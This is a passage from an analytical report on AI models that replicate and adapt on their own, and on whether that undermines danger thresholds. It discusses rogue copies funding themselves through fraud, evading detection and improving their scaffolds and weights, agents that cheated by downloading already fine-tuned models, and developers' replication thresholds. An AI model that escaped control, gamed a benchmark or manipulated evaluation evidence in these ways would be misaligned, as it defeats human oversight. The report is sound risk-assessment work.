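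Credit for the proof is in dispute. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians at New York University and Anthropic, allege that OpenAI drew on leaked details of their work. They had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, on unpublished drafts, and Buckmaster asked whether those drafts could have helped train the model. That September, Live Science reported that OpenAI denied seeing the work and said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

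Anthropic announced a smaller effort in biology the same month. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, nearly 20,000 agent-hours, and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents could easily divide the databases among themselves, but learning what the system does takes further research, and in early October nobody yet knew.

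CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports a similar dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

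For an evaluator, both disputes are about what the agents had besides computing power. An unpublished idea or a scientist's advice on where to look is part of the budget b in C(m, b). If the critics are right, some of the success came from that help, and the same number of agents without it might have failed. Copies outside human control could read published research, but they might have no expert to tell them which lead to follow.

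In smaller experiments, adding agents often stops helping early. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, all with the same total budget. The teams needed 58% to 515% more rounds of reasoning than a single agent, depending on how they were organised. In teams of more than three or four, each agent had too little of the budget left to reason well.

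That budget averaged 4,800 tokens per trial, about a ten-thousandth of what AISI allowed for one long cyber run. The budget was also fixed, so each added agent left less for the others. In a population of copies, each new copy can run on its own additional processor, so the limit of three or four agents does not apply, although there is still coordination overhead.

Copies of one model are also limited by their tendency to think alike. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew. The studies attributed this to redundant work, too little diversity and coordination overhead. A team can reduce the duplication by assigning each copy a different approach, but some of the copies then have to be good at planning.

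Feedback can matter more than the number of agents. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fifteen hard coding tasks with various token budgets. With 1,000 tokens, making independent attempts and keeping the best solved 80% of the tasks, while an agent that revised its work after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 78% and the revising agent solved 93%. With 20,000, the revising agent solved at least 97.8%, and adding a second agent as reviewer made no difference beyond chance. An evaluator who had tested only the smallest budget would have chosen the wrong method and underestimated the model's limit by about 20 points.

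### Whether an evaluator can extrapolate

These diminishing returns suggest an objection to this report's premise. If ability rises only with the logarithm of the budget, an evaluator can measure the trend on tests with small budgets and extrapolate it to a population of any plausible size. A rough estimate of that size would be enough, since an error of a factor of two would shift the forecast only by the gain from one doubling.

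MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* provides some support for the idea that there is a limit to how far copies of a weak model can catch up by multiplying. In every release period it examined, performance stopped rising after a certain number of tokens. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power needed about 25 times as much at run time to make up the difference, and models with more training scored higher at any given run-time budget.

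The forecast depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the tested range, and the agent with a 0.1% chance of success shows how badly that assumption can fail. Suppose an evaluator somehow knows the agent's exact chance of success with one attempt and with ten, and draws a straight line through those two points on a logarithmic scale.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success | Straight-line forecast |
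|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 3.7% |

The straight lines in published results are mostly averages over many tasks. One explanation, from AISI, is that each increase in the budget lets the model complete another group of longer tasks. If a benchmark has about as many tasks of one to ten hours as of ten to a hundred, the average rises steadily. The ability to do any one task may still appear quite suddenly, as it did with The Last Ones at 30 million tokens. The average also doesn't measure performance on tasks longer than any in the benchmark. Evaluators setting a danger threshold usually care about one particular task, so extrapolating from a smooth average is the wrong way to predict when a model will reach the threshold.

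Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent may use more computing power. The agent may be spending more relative to what a person would cost, or it may be doing a larger job, just as a person costs more for a week's work than for an hour's. Rising token use on long tasks therefore doesn't prove that returns are diminishing.

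Even for a single task, a few measurements may not show how scores grow with spending. METR describes two common patterns, in which each tenfold increase in spending raises the score by either a fixed amount or a fixed proportion. If a score goes from 1 to 2 when spending rises tenfold, both patterns fit, but after three more tenfold increases the score would be 5 under the first and 16 under the second.

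The curve also changes from one generation of models to the next. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, its estimate of the rate of progress in cyber ability over the past year rose by about 60%, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. An evaluator who used the slope of the older models' curve would have set the bound too low for the newer ones.

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) suggests that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 stopped benefiting from more computing at about the largest amount they had used on a task during training. Some recent models keep improving well past that point, and Tillman expects this to make testing for dangerous abilities much harder. Outsiders usually do not know how much computing a developer used per task in training, so they cannot tell whether a model is about to stop improving. AISI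 lists how to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones as an open question.

Even where the curve is well established, the evaluator needs an estimate of the budget, and how precise that estimate must be depends on the slope. Of the two populations considered earlier, the one on hijacked TV boxes might have the computing power of 40 H100s and the one funded by fraud that of 10,000, a difference of 250 times, or about eight doublings. At the 5.4 points per doubling in AISI's cyber illustration, not knowing which population to expect leaves an uncertainty of about 43 points, enough to make most upper bounds useless. At the 0.3 points per doubling that McFadyen and colleagues measured on SWE-Bench Pro, the uncertainty is about two and a half points, which a modest safety margin would cover.

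## Could the copies make themselves more capable?

A curve relating ability to spending describes one model with one set of weights. If copies can improve themselves, which is the fourth premise, an evaluator may have measured the curve of a model that the population no longer runs. Besides the fine-tuning, better scaffolds and new successors that Kinniment and colleagues had in mind, copies could keep notes and tools for later use, or install a newer open-weight model that someone else trained. These changes can take as little as a few thousand tokens or cost as much as tens of millions of dollars.

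### Notes, tools and scaffolds

Keeping notes requires no training data and uses only the tokens needed to write and reread them, though the agent has to judge which lessons will be useful again. In Zhou and Freeman's study, notes from earlier agents nearly doubled a small model's success at installation. Agents can also build libraries of skills to use in later tasks. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mentions two systems that do this, Voyager and Memento-Skills. A copy could pass on such a library with its weights.

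Rewriting the scaffold takes more computation, because each change has to be tested. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a coding agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent read the records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The researchers' program tested each new version and chose which ones would make the next changes. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, had risen from 20% to 50%. The weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed, so the gains came from features such as better editing tools and a way of managing long histories. When the original agent wrote all the changes, the results were worse, which suggests that improved versions were also better at making improvements.

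The agent in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. It could compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its own attempt with one by an agent from another line of descent. In about 40 hours on eight H100s, its score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. At the $48 a day per chip assumed earlier, this would cost about $640. Without the comparisons between lines of descent, the agent reached only 74.6%. A large population would have many lines to compare, if its copies could exchange records without being detected.

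Some of these gains may come from scaffolds that happen to suit the tasks used to select them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) therefore scored their final agents on tasks not used in the search. Liu and colleagues also tested their Polyglot scaffold, unchanged, on two other benchmarks.

| Study | Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Did these tasks guide the search? |
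|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% | partly |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% | no |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 55.0% | no |
| Darzi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot | 57.4% | 65.2% | no |
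| Darzi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Polyglot | 22.0% | 28.4% | no |

The agents gained between 6 and 13 points on new tasks, compared with 30 or more on the tasks that guided the search. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and search methods, but it suggests that the larger gains overstate how much a rewritten scaffold helps in general.

All three searches relied on automatic checks of whether code worked. Darzi and colleagues used 9,280 of these checks in a single Polyglot run. A population of copies could practise on public programming exercises in the same way, but it would have no automatic check for keeping customers or avoiding the police. Copies might have to use a new scaffold for weeks to find out whether it was better at business, and the difference in income could still be due to luck.

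C(m, b) already assumes the best possible use of the budget, including the best scaffold. An agent that rewrites its scaffold therefore brings its actual performance closer to C without raising C. An evaluator can run the same process before release and test the resulting agent. This is affordable at a few hundred dollars a run, although a population of copies could keep searching for years.

### Compute-equivalent gain

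Comparing a better scaffold with a better model requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement as an enhancement added after training. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after enhancement as a model trained with compute C′, the gain is C′/C.

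One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Davidson's team estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computing more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning had used about 0.1% as much computing as Toolformer's original training.

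Such a gain applies only to the tasks measured. A calculator, for example, does not help a model write a more convincing email. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Some enhancements also make a model much more expensive to run. One agent scaffold had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test but multiplied the running cost by about 80, which a copy that has to pay for its own computing might not be able to afford.

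The models in that review are now old, but its general finding has held up. With its rewritten scaffold, Qwen3.6-35B scored higher on Polyglot than GPT-5. Liu and colleagues say Qwen3.6-35B has about 117 times fewer parameters than GPT-5. That figure depends on an outside estimate of GPT-5's size, and it compares parameters rather than training compute, so it does not give a compute-equivalent gain.

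### Fine-tuning

To change a model's weights, an agent needs processors with enough memory, and either training examples or a way to score attempts. It also has to manage an experiment that runs for hours. In 2023, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters was one of the hardest tasks Kinniment and colleagues set.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, internet access and ten hours with one H100 processor. The processor time cost up to about $30. Each agent had to find its own data and write its own training code to raise the model's score on one benchmark. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 began training a Google model on about 200,000 examples, but that attempt ran out of time after nearly six hours. It then cut the examples to 20,000, repaired a fault in the finished model and trained again. The model went from solving none of the programming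 problems to solving 37.3%.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. That gain is less impressive given that the base models reached 18.1% with just a few worked examples in the prompt. Versions fine-tuned by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. On narrow skills, though, agents sometimes did better than the developers. One agent trained a Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. A population of copies that supported itself through one kind of fraud might need only narrow skills.

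Agents have improved at this quickly. In March, the open-weight model GLM-5 averaged 13.9% on the benchmark. By November, its successor GLM-5.2 averaged 32.9% with a more specialised scaffold, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026). The scaffold probably accounts for part of the difference, but a population of copies could use that scaffold too.

Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM-5.3 to be better at fine-tuning. They collected 350 records of successful training experiments and had the model judge each decision in them. They then trained it on the records, leaving out the decisions it had judged poor. Its score on six tasks from the benchmark rose from 36.6 to 48.2. The model had helped to choose the training data that improved it, but people designed the process and supplied the computing power. Zheng and colleagues also cite research in which agents could repair code and repeat training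 runs but rarely changed their strategy when the results were bad.

In all these tests, the agent trained a model much smaller than itself. A copy that wanted to improve its own weights would have to train a model of its own size, which usually takes more memory than running it. Fifteen TV boxes that can barely run a 26-billion-parameter model would be useless for training it. A population of copies that rents data-centre processors could train a model that size, and nothing in the 2026 results suggests that the best agents would lack the skill.

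### Training a successor

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. The TV-box botnet, with computing power worth $1,920 a day, would take about 70 years to supply that much. The population that collects $200 million a year from fraud could pay for it with three months' income if it spent nothing on rent during that time. With today's better chips and methods, the same money would buy a better model, but the laboratories have those chips and methods too and spend far more. Training also requires the processors to exchange data quickly, which would be difficult for a population scattered over many hidden sites.

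The best evidence on whether AI has the necessary research skills comes from AI laboratories. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also had agents study whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing, which even a small population of copies could afford. However, the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people chose the problem and decided how to score it.

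OpenAI's figures cover ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated the measurements in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the rise may not reflect ability alone.

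Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing software to run models and serve them to users. Every copy depends on software that runs models, but a single installation needs much simpler software than OpenAI does, and much of that software is free to download.

The agents achieved all these results using a laboratory's computing, code and unpublished data, with experts setting the goals. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. That daily amount would rent 50 H100s, which have more computing power than the TV-box botnet, and it excludes the experiments the agents ran. OpenAI describes computing as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink, and it would be the first obstacle for a population of skilled agents with few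 processors.

### Falling behind the laboratories

These costs give the strongest reason to doubt the fourth premise. A population of copies with little computing power cannot train frontier models, so the laboratories' models would keep improving while the copies did not. The gap may be widening faster than before. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. Using these data, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Companies and police forces with access to the newest models would have a growing advantage over copies still running on old weights.

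That advantage would help defenders find the copies and protect likely victims, but it would not keep the copies below a fixed danger threshold. If the threshold is the ability to design a certain weapon, the copies cross it once they can design that weapon, however far ahead the laboratories are by then. For computer break-ins, the threshold may rise, because defenders with better models repair more flaws and the remaining ones are harder to exploit.

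A population of copies that has fallen behind the frontier can also still make cheap improvements. The Polyglot scaffold cost a few hundred dollars in computing, and each fine-tuning run in PostTrainBench cost tens of dollars. These improvements raise a model's performance but don't let it keep pace with the frontier, and each search will probably find less than the one before.

Published weights are a more serious problem for the objection, because they let the copies benefit from training that others have paid for. To switch to a newer model, a copy has to find out which one is better, download it and have enough memory to run it. Public benchmark scores would help it choose. In the Palisade experiment, Claude and GPT agents installed another developer's model in place of their own. Rank and colleagues saw agents do something similar without being asked. When told to train a model, some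 downloaded one that its developer had already fine-tuned. The researchers treated this as cheating, but it would be the cheapest way for a population of copies to improve.

The copies could keep some of their own improvements when they changed models. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a scaffold that Qwen3.6-35B had developed on SWE-bench. DeepSeek's score on 60 SWE-bench tasks rose from 45% with the original scaffold to 75% with the new one.

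Several things could interrupt this inheritance. Developers might stop publishing the weights of their best models. A newer model might need more memory than the copies could pay for. It might also refuse to take part, as some models did in the Palisade tests, and the copies would then have to fine-tune it. But as long as developers keep releasing capable open-weight models that the copies can run, the population's lag behind the laboratories would stay at roughly the time that open-weight developers need to catch up.

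### Whether a switch still counts as replication

Under the definition by Kinniment and colleagues, a system capable of ARA installs its own weights on new machines. A copy that installs a different model has not replicated in that sense, but it passes on the scaffold, notes, money and accounts, so the operation can continue without the original model.

If the copies install a stronger model, they can invalidate an upper bound on what a release could lead to, but not one on the original model's own ability. Suppose an evaluator shows that model A cannot score above 70 on a scale of dangerous ability, where the threshold is 75. A population that started with A later installs model B, which scores 80. The claim about A's own ability is still true, but the claim that releasing A would not lead to a population above the threshold has turned out to be false. No test of A could have revealed this,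 because B did not yet exist.

One could also count B as a tool and so as part of A's budget. The upper bound for A, or for any agent that can install and operate other models, would then be at least the ability of the best model it can obtain. This is valid but not very informative, since the same is true of any person with a rented server. Most of the added ability comes from the release of B. A contributes a population that already has money and machines and needs no human to operate it.

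### Selection among copies

Selection, a possibility Grey and Segerie raised, could also change the population if copies pass on differences in their notes, scaffolds or weights. Suppose one copy in a thousand has a scaffold that lets its lineage grow by 15% a day, while the others grow by 10%. After about five months, its descendants would make up half the population. Half the copies would then differ from the original version that the evaluator tested.

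Researchers have observed selection among AI agents in the laboratory. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, better-scoring versions were more likely to produce descendants, and the agents improved over many generations. But the researchers' program selected agents based on their benchmark scores, and the agents could not change its rules. The replication experiments described earlier measured how far copies spread, but not whether some versions displaced others. The argument that income and survival would have a similar effect on an independent population is still theoretical.

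Selection of that kind might work less well than it did in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues kept weaker agents in an archive because a feature that brought no immediate gain could become useful later. When they built only on the most recent version, the results were worse. An independent population would have no archive unless its copies maintained one. A copy that couldn't pay its rent would shut down, and any half-finished improvement could be lost with it.

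Selection would not necessarily make the copies more dangerous, either. In the earlier example, copies that earned $60 a day and paid $48 for a processor grew in number by 10% a day. A smaller model that earned only $40 a day but cost $20 to run would have $20 left, so with the same setup cost of $120 it would grow by nearly 17% a day. The weaker model would gradually come to make up most of the population. If the evaluator was worried about the stronger model's knowledge of biology, the population would become safer in that respect as it grew. Whether the cheaper or the more capable version spreads faster depends on the prices of processors and of the copies' work, which an evaluator cannot learn by testing the model.

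## Is replication the right place for a danger threshold?

Most danger thresholds are tied to a particular harm. For example, a developer decides how much help with a biological weapon would be too much, and strengthens its safeguards before a model can give that much. A threshold at ARA would instead protect the tests for all the other harms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each adopted some form of replication threshold in 2023 or 2024, and each later demoted or removed it.

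### One threshold for many harms

Suppose a developer has three inability arguments, about cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud. If its testers use a poor scaffold for the biology tasks, they may underestimate the model's skill in biology, but this doesn't affect the cyber result. An error about the budget affects all three arguments. If the developer allows for 100 times the test budget in each argument, and copies of the model obtain 1,000 times the test budget, all three allowances are too small.

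A developer can require stronger safeguards before a model reaches autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) without deciding which harm is most likely or foreseeing every harm. Someone worried only about ransomware, one of the harms Kinniment and colleagues list, has the same reason to want this threshold as someone worried about all of them. The threshold has to be below ARA because a developer that waits until a model has passed that point will have lost much of the evidence about which other safeguards the model needs.

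ARA also removes a way of correcting mistakes. A developer that finds an error in an upper bound can normally withdraw the model, which makes it more reasonable to rely on an imperfect bound. But copies that rent their own servers would keep running after the withdrawal.

A simpler defence of the threshold is that one easier test can stand in for many harder ones. Renting servers, installing software and finding customers take roughly the skill of a decent software engineer, while most routes to a catastrophe take an expert, so a model that can't support itself probably can't do anything worse. This reasoning holds only if models gain the abilities in that order, which seemed likely in 2023. By late 2026 a Claude model had found and exploited real software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's agents had solved a famous mathematics problem, but no test had shown a model covering its own computing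 costs without human help. A model could now fail a test of ARA and still be an expert attacker. The argument about budgets still holds, because it doesn't depend on which ability comes first.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model would reach the third level, ASL-3, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of "autonomous replication in the lab". Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could not meet a level's requirements in time. The ASL-3 requirements included protecting the weights well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and states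 could do so only at significant expense.

The replication test was to use tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic gave five provisional examples, including writing a worm for almost undefended machines, fine-tuning a language model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday, and adding a feature to web software. A model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected someone could easily improve a 10% success rate. Passing half the tasks would meet the threshold. At the planned limit of about $1,000 per attempt, the whole test would have cost up to $50,000.

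Anthropic thought a model at this level was unlikely to persist in the real world or get past even simple security. It worried that someone might steal the weights, and that later improvements might then enable the model to spread. It tentatively set a higher level, ASL-4, for a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

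Along with its guess about ASL-4, Anthropic warned, much as Kinniment and colleagues argued, that such models might be extremely hard to measure because nobody could easily foresee how much a large group of well-funded AI systems might achieve together. It also conceded that nobody could put a true upper bound on the abilities of existing models. On this view, upper bounds are already uncertain below the replication threshold, and passing it would make them harder to establish.

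In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2024) turned the threshold into a checkpoint, defined as the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks without help. A model that reached the checkpoint would not automatically need ASL-3 safeguards, but Anthropic would aim to have met or nearly met the ASL-3 security standard by then, and would begin testing for more serious abilities. It mentioned autonomous replication only in brackets, as one of the abilities the checkpoint might foreshadow.

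According to the changelog of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company chose the original threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* had objected that the company changed the threshold without explaining its reasoning. The changelog does give a reason, but it doesn't describe what Anthropic had learned about the threats.

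Anthropic judged that weak replication was not dangerous enough in itself to need stronger safeguards, but it did not discuss whether a model capable of replication would make the results of other tests less reliable. In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, partly because automated research might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. The company thus still had a threshold that protected its other tests, but that threshold now depended on research instead of replication.

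Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the checkpoint, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed it. The four thresholds in version 3.0 cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, opportunities for AI systems to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. As Air and colleagues note, replication is no longer among the thresholds. It had not been a trigger for ASL-3 since version 2.0, so version 3.0 removed only the checkpoint for it. Version 3.4, in force from July, has the same four thresholds with some new wording.

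Of the four, the one about sabotage is closest to the original concern. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, especially inside AI companies. A population of copies that supported itself through fraud would not hold such a trusted position, so it could grow large without being covered.

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, not to replication. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. In 2023 Anthropic had taken a stricter position, writing that the danger from other companies' language models did not make the same danger acceptable in its own.

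Open-weight models can already copy themselves to poorly defended machines, so a company that kept its closed model from doing the same would prevent little additional harm. It could prevent more if its model could earn enough money to keep itself running and the open models could not. A company's danger threshold is therefore most useful for abilities that open models still lack.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR

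OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered replication under "model autonomy", one of its tracked risk categories. Version 2, in April 2025, moved replication to a list of research categories. Air and colleagues point out that under that version OpenAI would keep studying replication, but it no longer determined whether a model could be released. OpenAI reserved the tracked list for risks that met several criteria, including a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the ability. Replication in the narrow sense is fairly easy to measure, but the route from there to severe harm is longer and less certain.

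Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, came closest to the definition by Kinniment and colleagues. It included an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies on rented hardware. The second version, in February 2025, dropped this level and added others for models that might act against their developers. The new levels concerned instrumental reasoning, meaning here working out how to pursue a goal covertly. A model reaches the first of them when, without further protections, Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model would seriously undermine human control.

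A model could meet one of the two Google DeepMind levels without meeting the other. For example, a model that ran a profitable business and openly reported everything it did could meet only the 2024 level, while one that secretly interfered with its developer's research could meet only the 2025 level, even if it couldn't pay for a single server.

In 2024, METR, where the idea of ARA originated, also shifted its focus from defining a specific replication threshold to measuring general autonomy. A single measure of general autonomy, such as a time horizon, can help assess replication, automated research and sabotage. However, no particular time horizon marks the point at which a model begins to control its own budget, so someone still has to decide which horizon is too long. A model's success in business may also depend on skills that the tests leave out.

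### What governments have adopted

Governments have named replication as a danger without setting a threshold for it. At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, ministers agreed that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, and gave autonomous replication and adaptation without human approval as one example. Companies at the same summit promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but each could choose its own.

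Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists models making copies of themselves among possible systemic risks. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties by themselves. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. It includes self-replication among the abilities developers should consider when identifying systemic risks, and treats loss of control as a risk they must assess. It lets developers define the levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

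California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. This is close to the idea of escape, which Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition of ARA. A stolen model that earned money and copied itself on its thieves' instructions would meet that definition but might never evade its user's control.

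### Copies that developers and customers already run

Replication may not deserve its own threshold, partly because developers and their customers already run more copies than a rogue population could easily afford. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If large numbers of copies make a test result unreliable, the result was unreliable as soon as the developer had enough processors to run them, whether or not the model could pay for processors itself.

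This is a good reason to test models with large budgets. The relevant b_max, however, is the largest amount that one person or group can direct at one harmful task, which the total number of copies in use does not measure. Suppose a million customers each spend $100 on a model. Together they spend $100 million, as much as the largest population in the earlier invented example, which scored 85 on the scale of dangerous ability. But customers with separate aims do not combine their budgets, so each would score only 55 by the same formula. A developer can limit b_max by capping each account, although someone may get around the cap by opening many accounts under false names.

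A population of copies outside human control might also split into thousands of lineages that compete for customers and share nothing. An evaluator would then need to know the budget of the largest cooperating group, which could be a small part of the population's total budget. Copies with the same weights might cooperate more easily than a million strangers would, but no experiment has tested this with a population that supports itself.

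The comparison is harder to make when the developer runs the copies, since it can direct all its processors at one task. The developer can count these copies and switch them off, but only as reliably as its records allow. Anthropic plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development and AI systems that search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. It also warns that, once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, evaluators must consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. A large number of internal copies could therefore weaken an upper bound too. But the developer still knows roughly how much computing power it owns, which gives the evaluator a figure for b_max.

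Nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model, even if humans run all of them. An evaluator can estimate what criminals or companies are likely to spend, but the developer can't cap their budgets or take back the weights. A replication threshold for these models therefore has to apply before publication and allow for improvements others may make afterwards.

A self-funded population of AI copies could also make it harder to slow AI development. If governments ordered a pause, hidden copies could keep developing AI even though companies with offices and employees would find the order difficult to ignore. This would matter little at first, because the copies would have far less computing power than the companies had, and governments able to enforce a pause could probably also restrict processor sales. But over a pause of several years, the copies would have more time to catch up.

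### Whether automated research matters sooner

Anthropic's order of priorities has reversed since 2023, when it expected early signs of replication at ASL-3 and guessed that autonomous AI research would belong to ASL-4. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company stated in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. By then, no experiment had shown a model with all four ARA abilities.

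The case for watching research first is strong. A developer has the processors, data and staff that a population of copies would lack. If AI speeds up the developer's work, better models arrive sooner, and so does every other dangerous ability. In Anthropic's illustration, a year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in training compute. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests gave no good assurance about models with 100 times the effective compute. Progress would reach that limit in just over two years at the slower rate and just over one at the faster rate.

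Defining the research threshold has been difficult, though. Anthropic has changed the definition repeatedly:

| Version of the policy | What meets the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | These two abilities are separate thresholds, with stricter security for the second. |
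| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. |

Under the latest definition, AI could do much of the research without meeting the second condition. If progress from other causes slowed and AI only made up the difference, the overall rate of progress would not double. Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed in that case, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

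The November determination shows how far this threshold has moved from a test of a model. According to Zinner, Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a specific model, while the determination is about where the company's research is heading. But an outside evaluator could not check the determination by testing any model, and would need the company's internal data and have to trust its forecasts.

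A replication threshold is easier for outsiders to check. Anyone with enough hardware can test whether an open-weight model can install itself on another machine, and could in principle test whether it can earn more than it costs to run. These tests would also apply to developers that do little research with AI but publish capable weights.

The two thresholds also protect different parts of an upper bound. In the notation C(m, b), automated research changes m, because new models replace the tested one more quickly. Replication changes b, because the copies gain resources that nobody gave them. A developer that accelerates its research can at least test each new model before releasing it, but it can't test a population of copies that has left its control. A replication threshold is therefore not redundant, even if automated research comes first.

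### Weak replicators and false alarms

A population of weak copies might do very little damage. It might earn a small income from honest work, or spread through cheap devices too slowly to accomplish much. Anthropic's decision that early signs of replication did not require ASL-3 safeguards therefore looks reasonable. Small open-weight models have since shown much stronger signs than Anthropic's 2023 tests were designed to detect, yet Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026 that a full rogue replicator still did not exist.

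Responding too early also has drawbacks. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5% to 10% of its employees working on security or closely related tasks to meet its ASL-3 security standard. A company that makes this effort for a harmless model has less time for other risks, and after several false alarms its managers may stop taking the threshold seriously.

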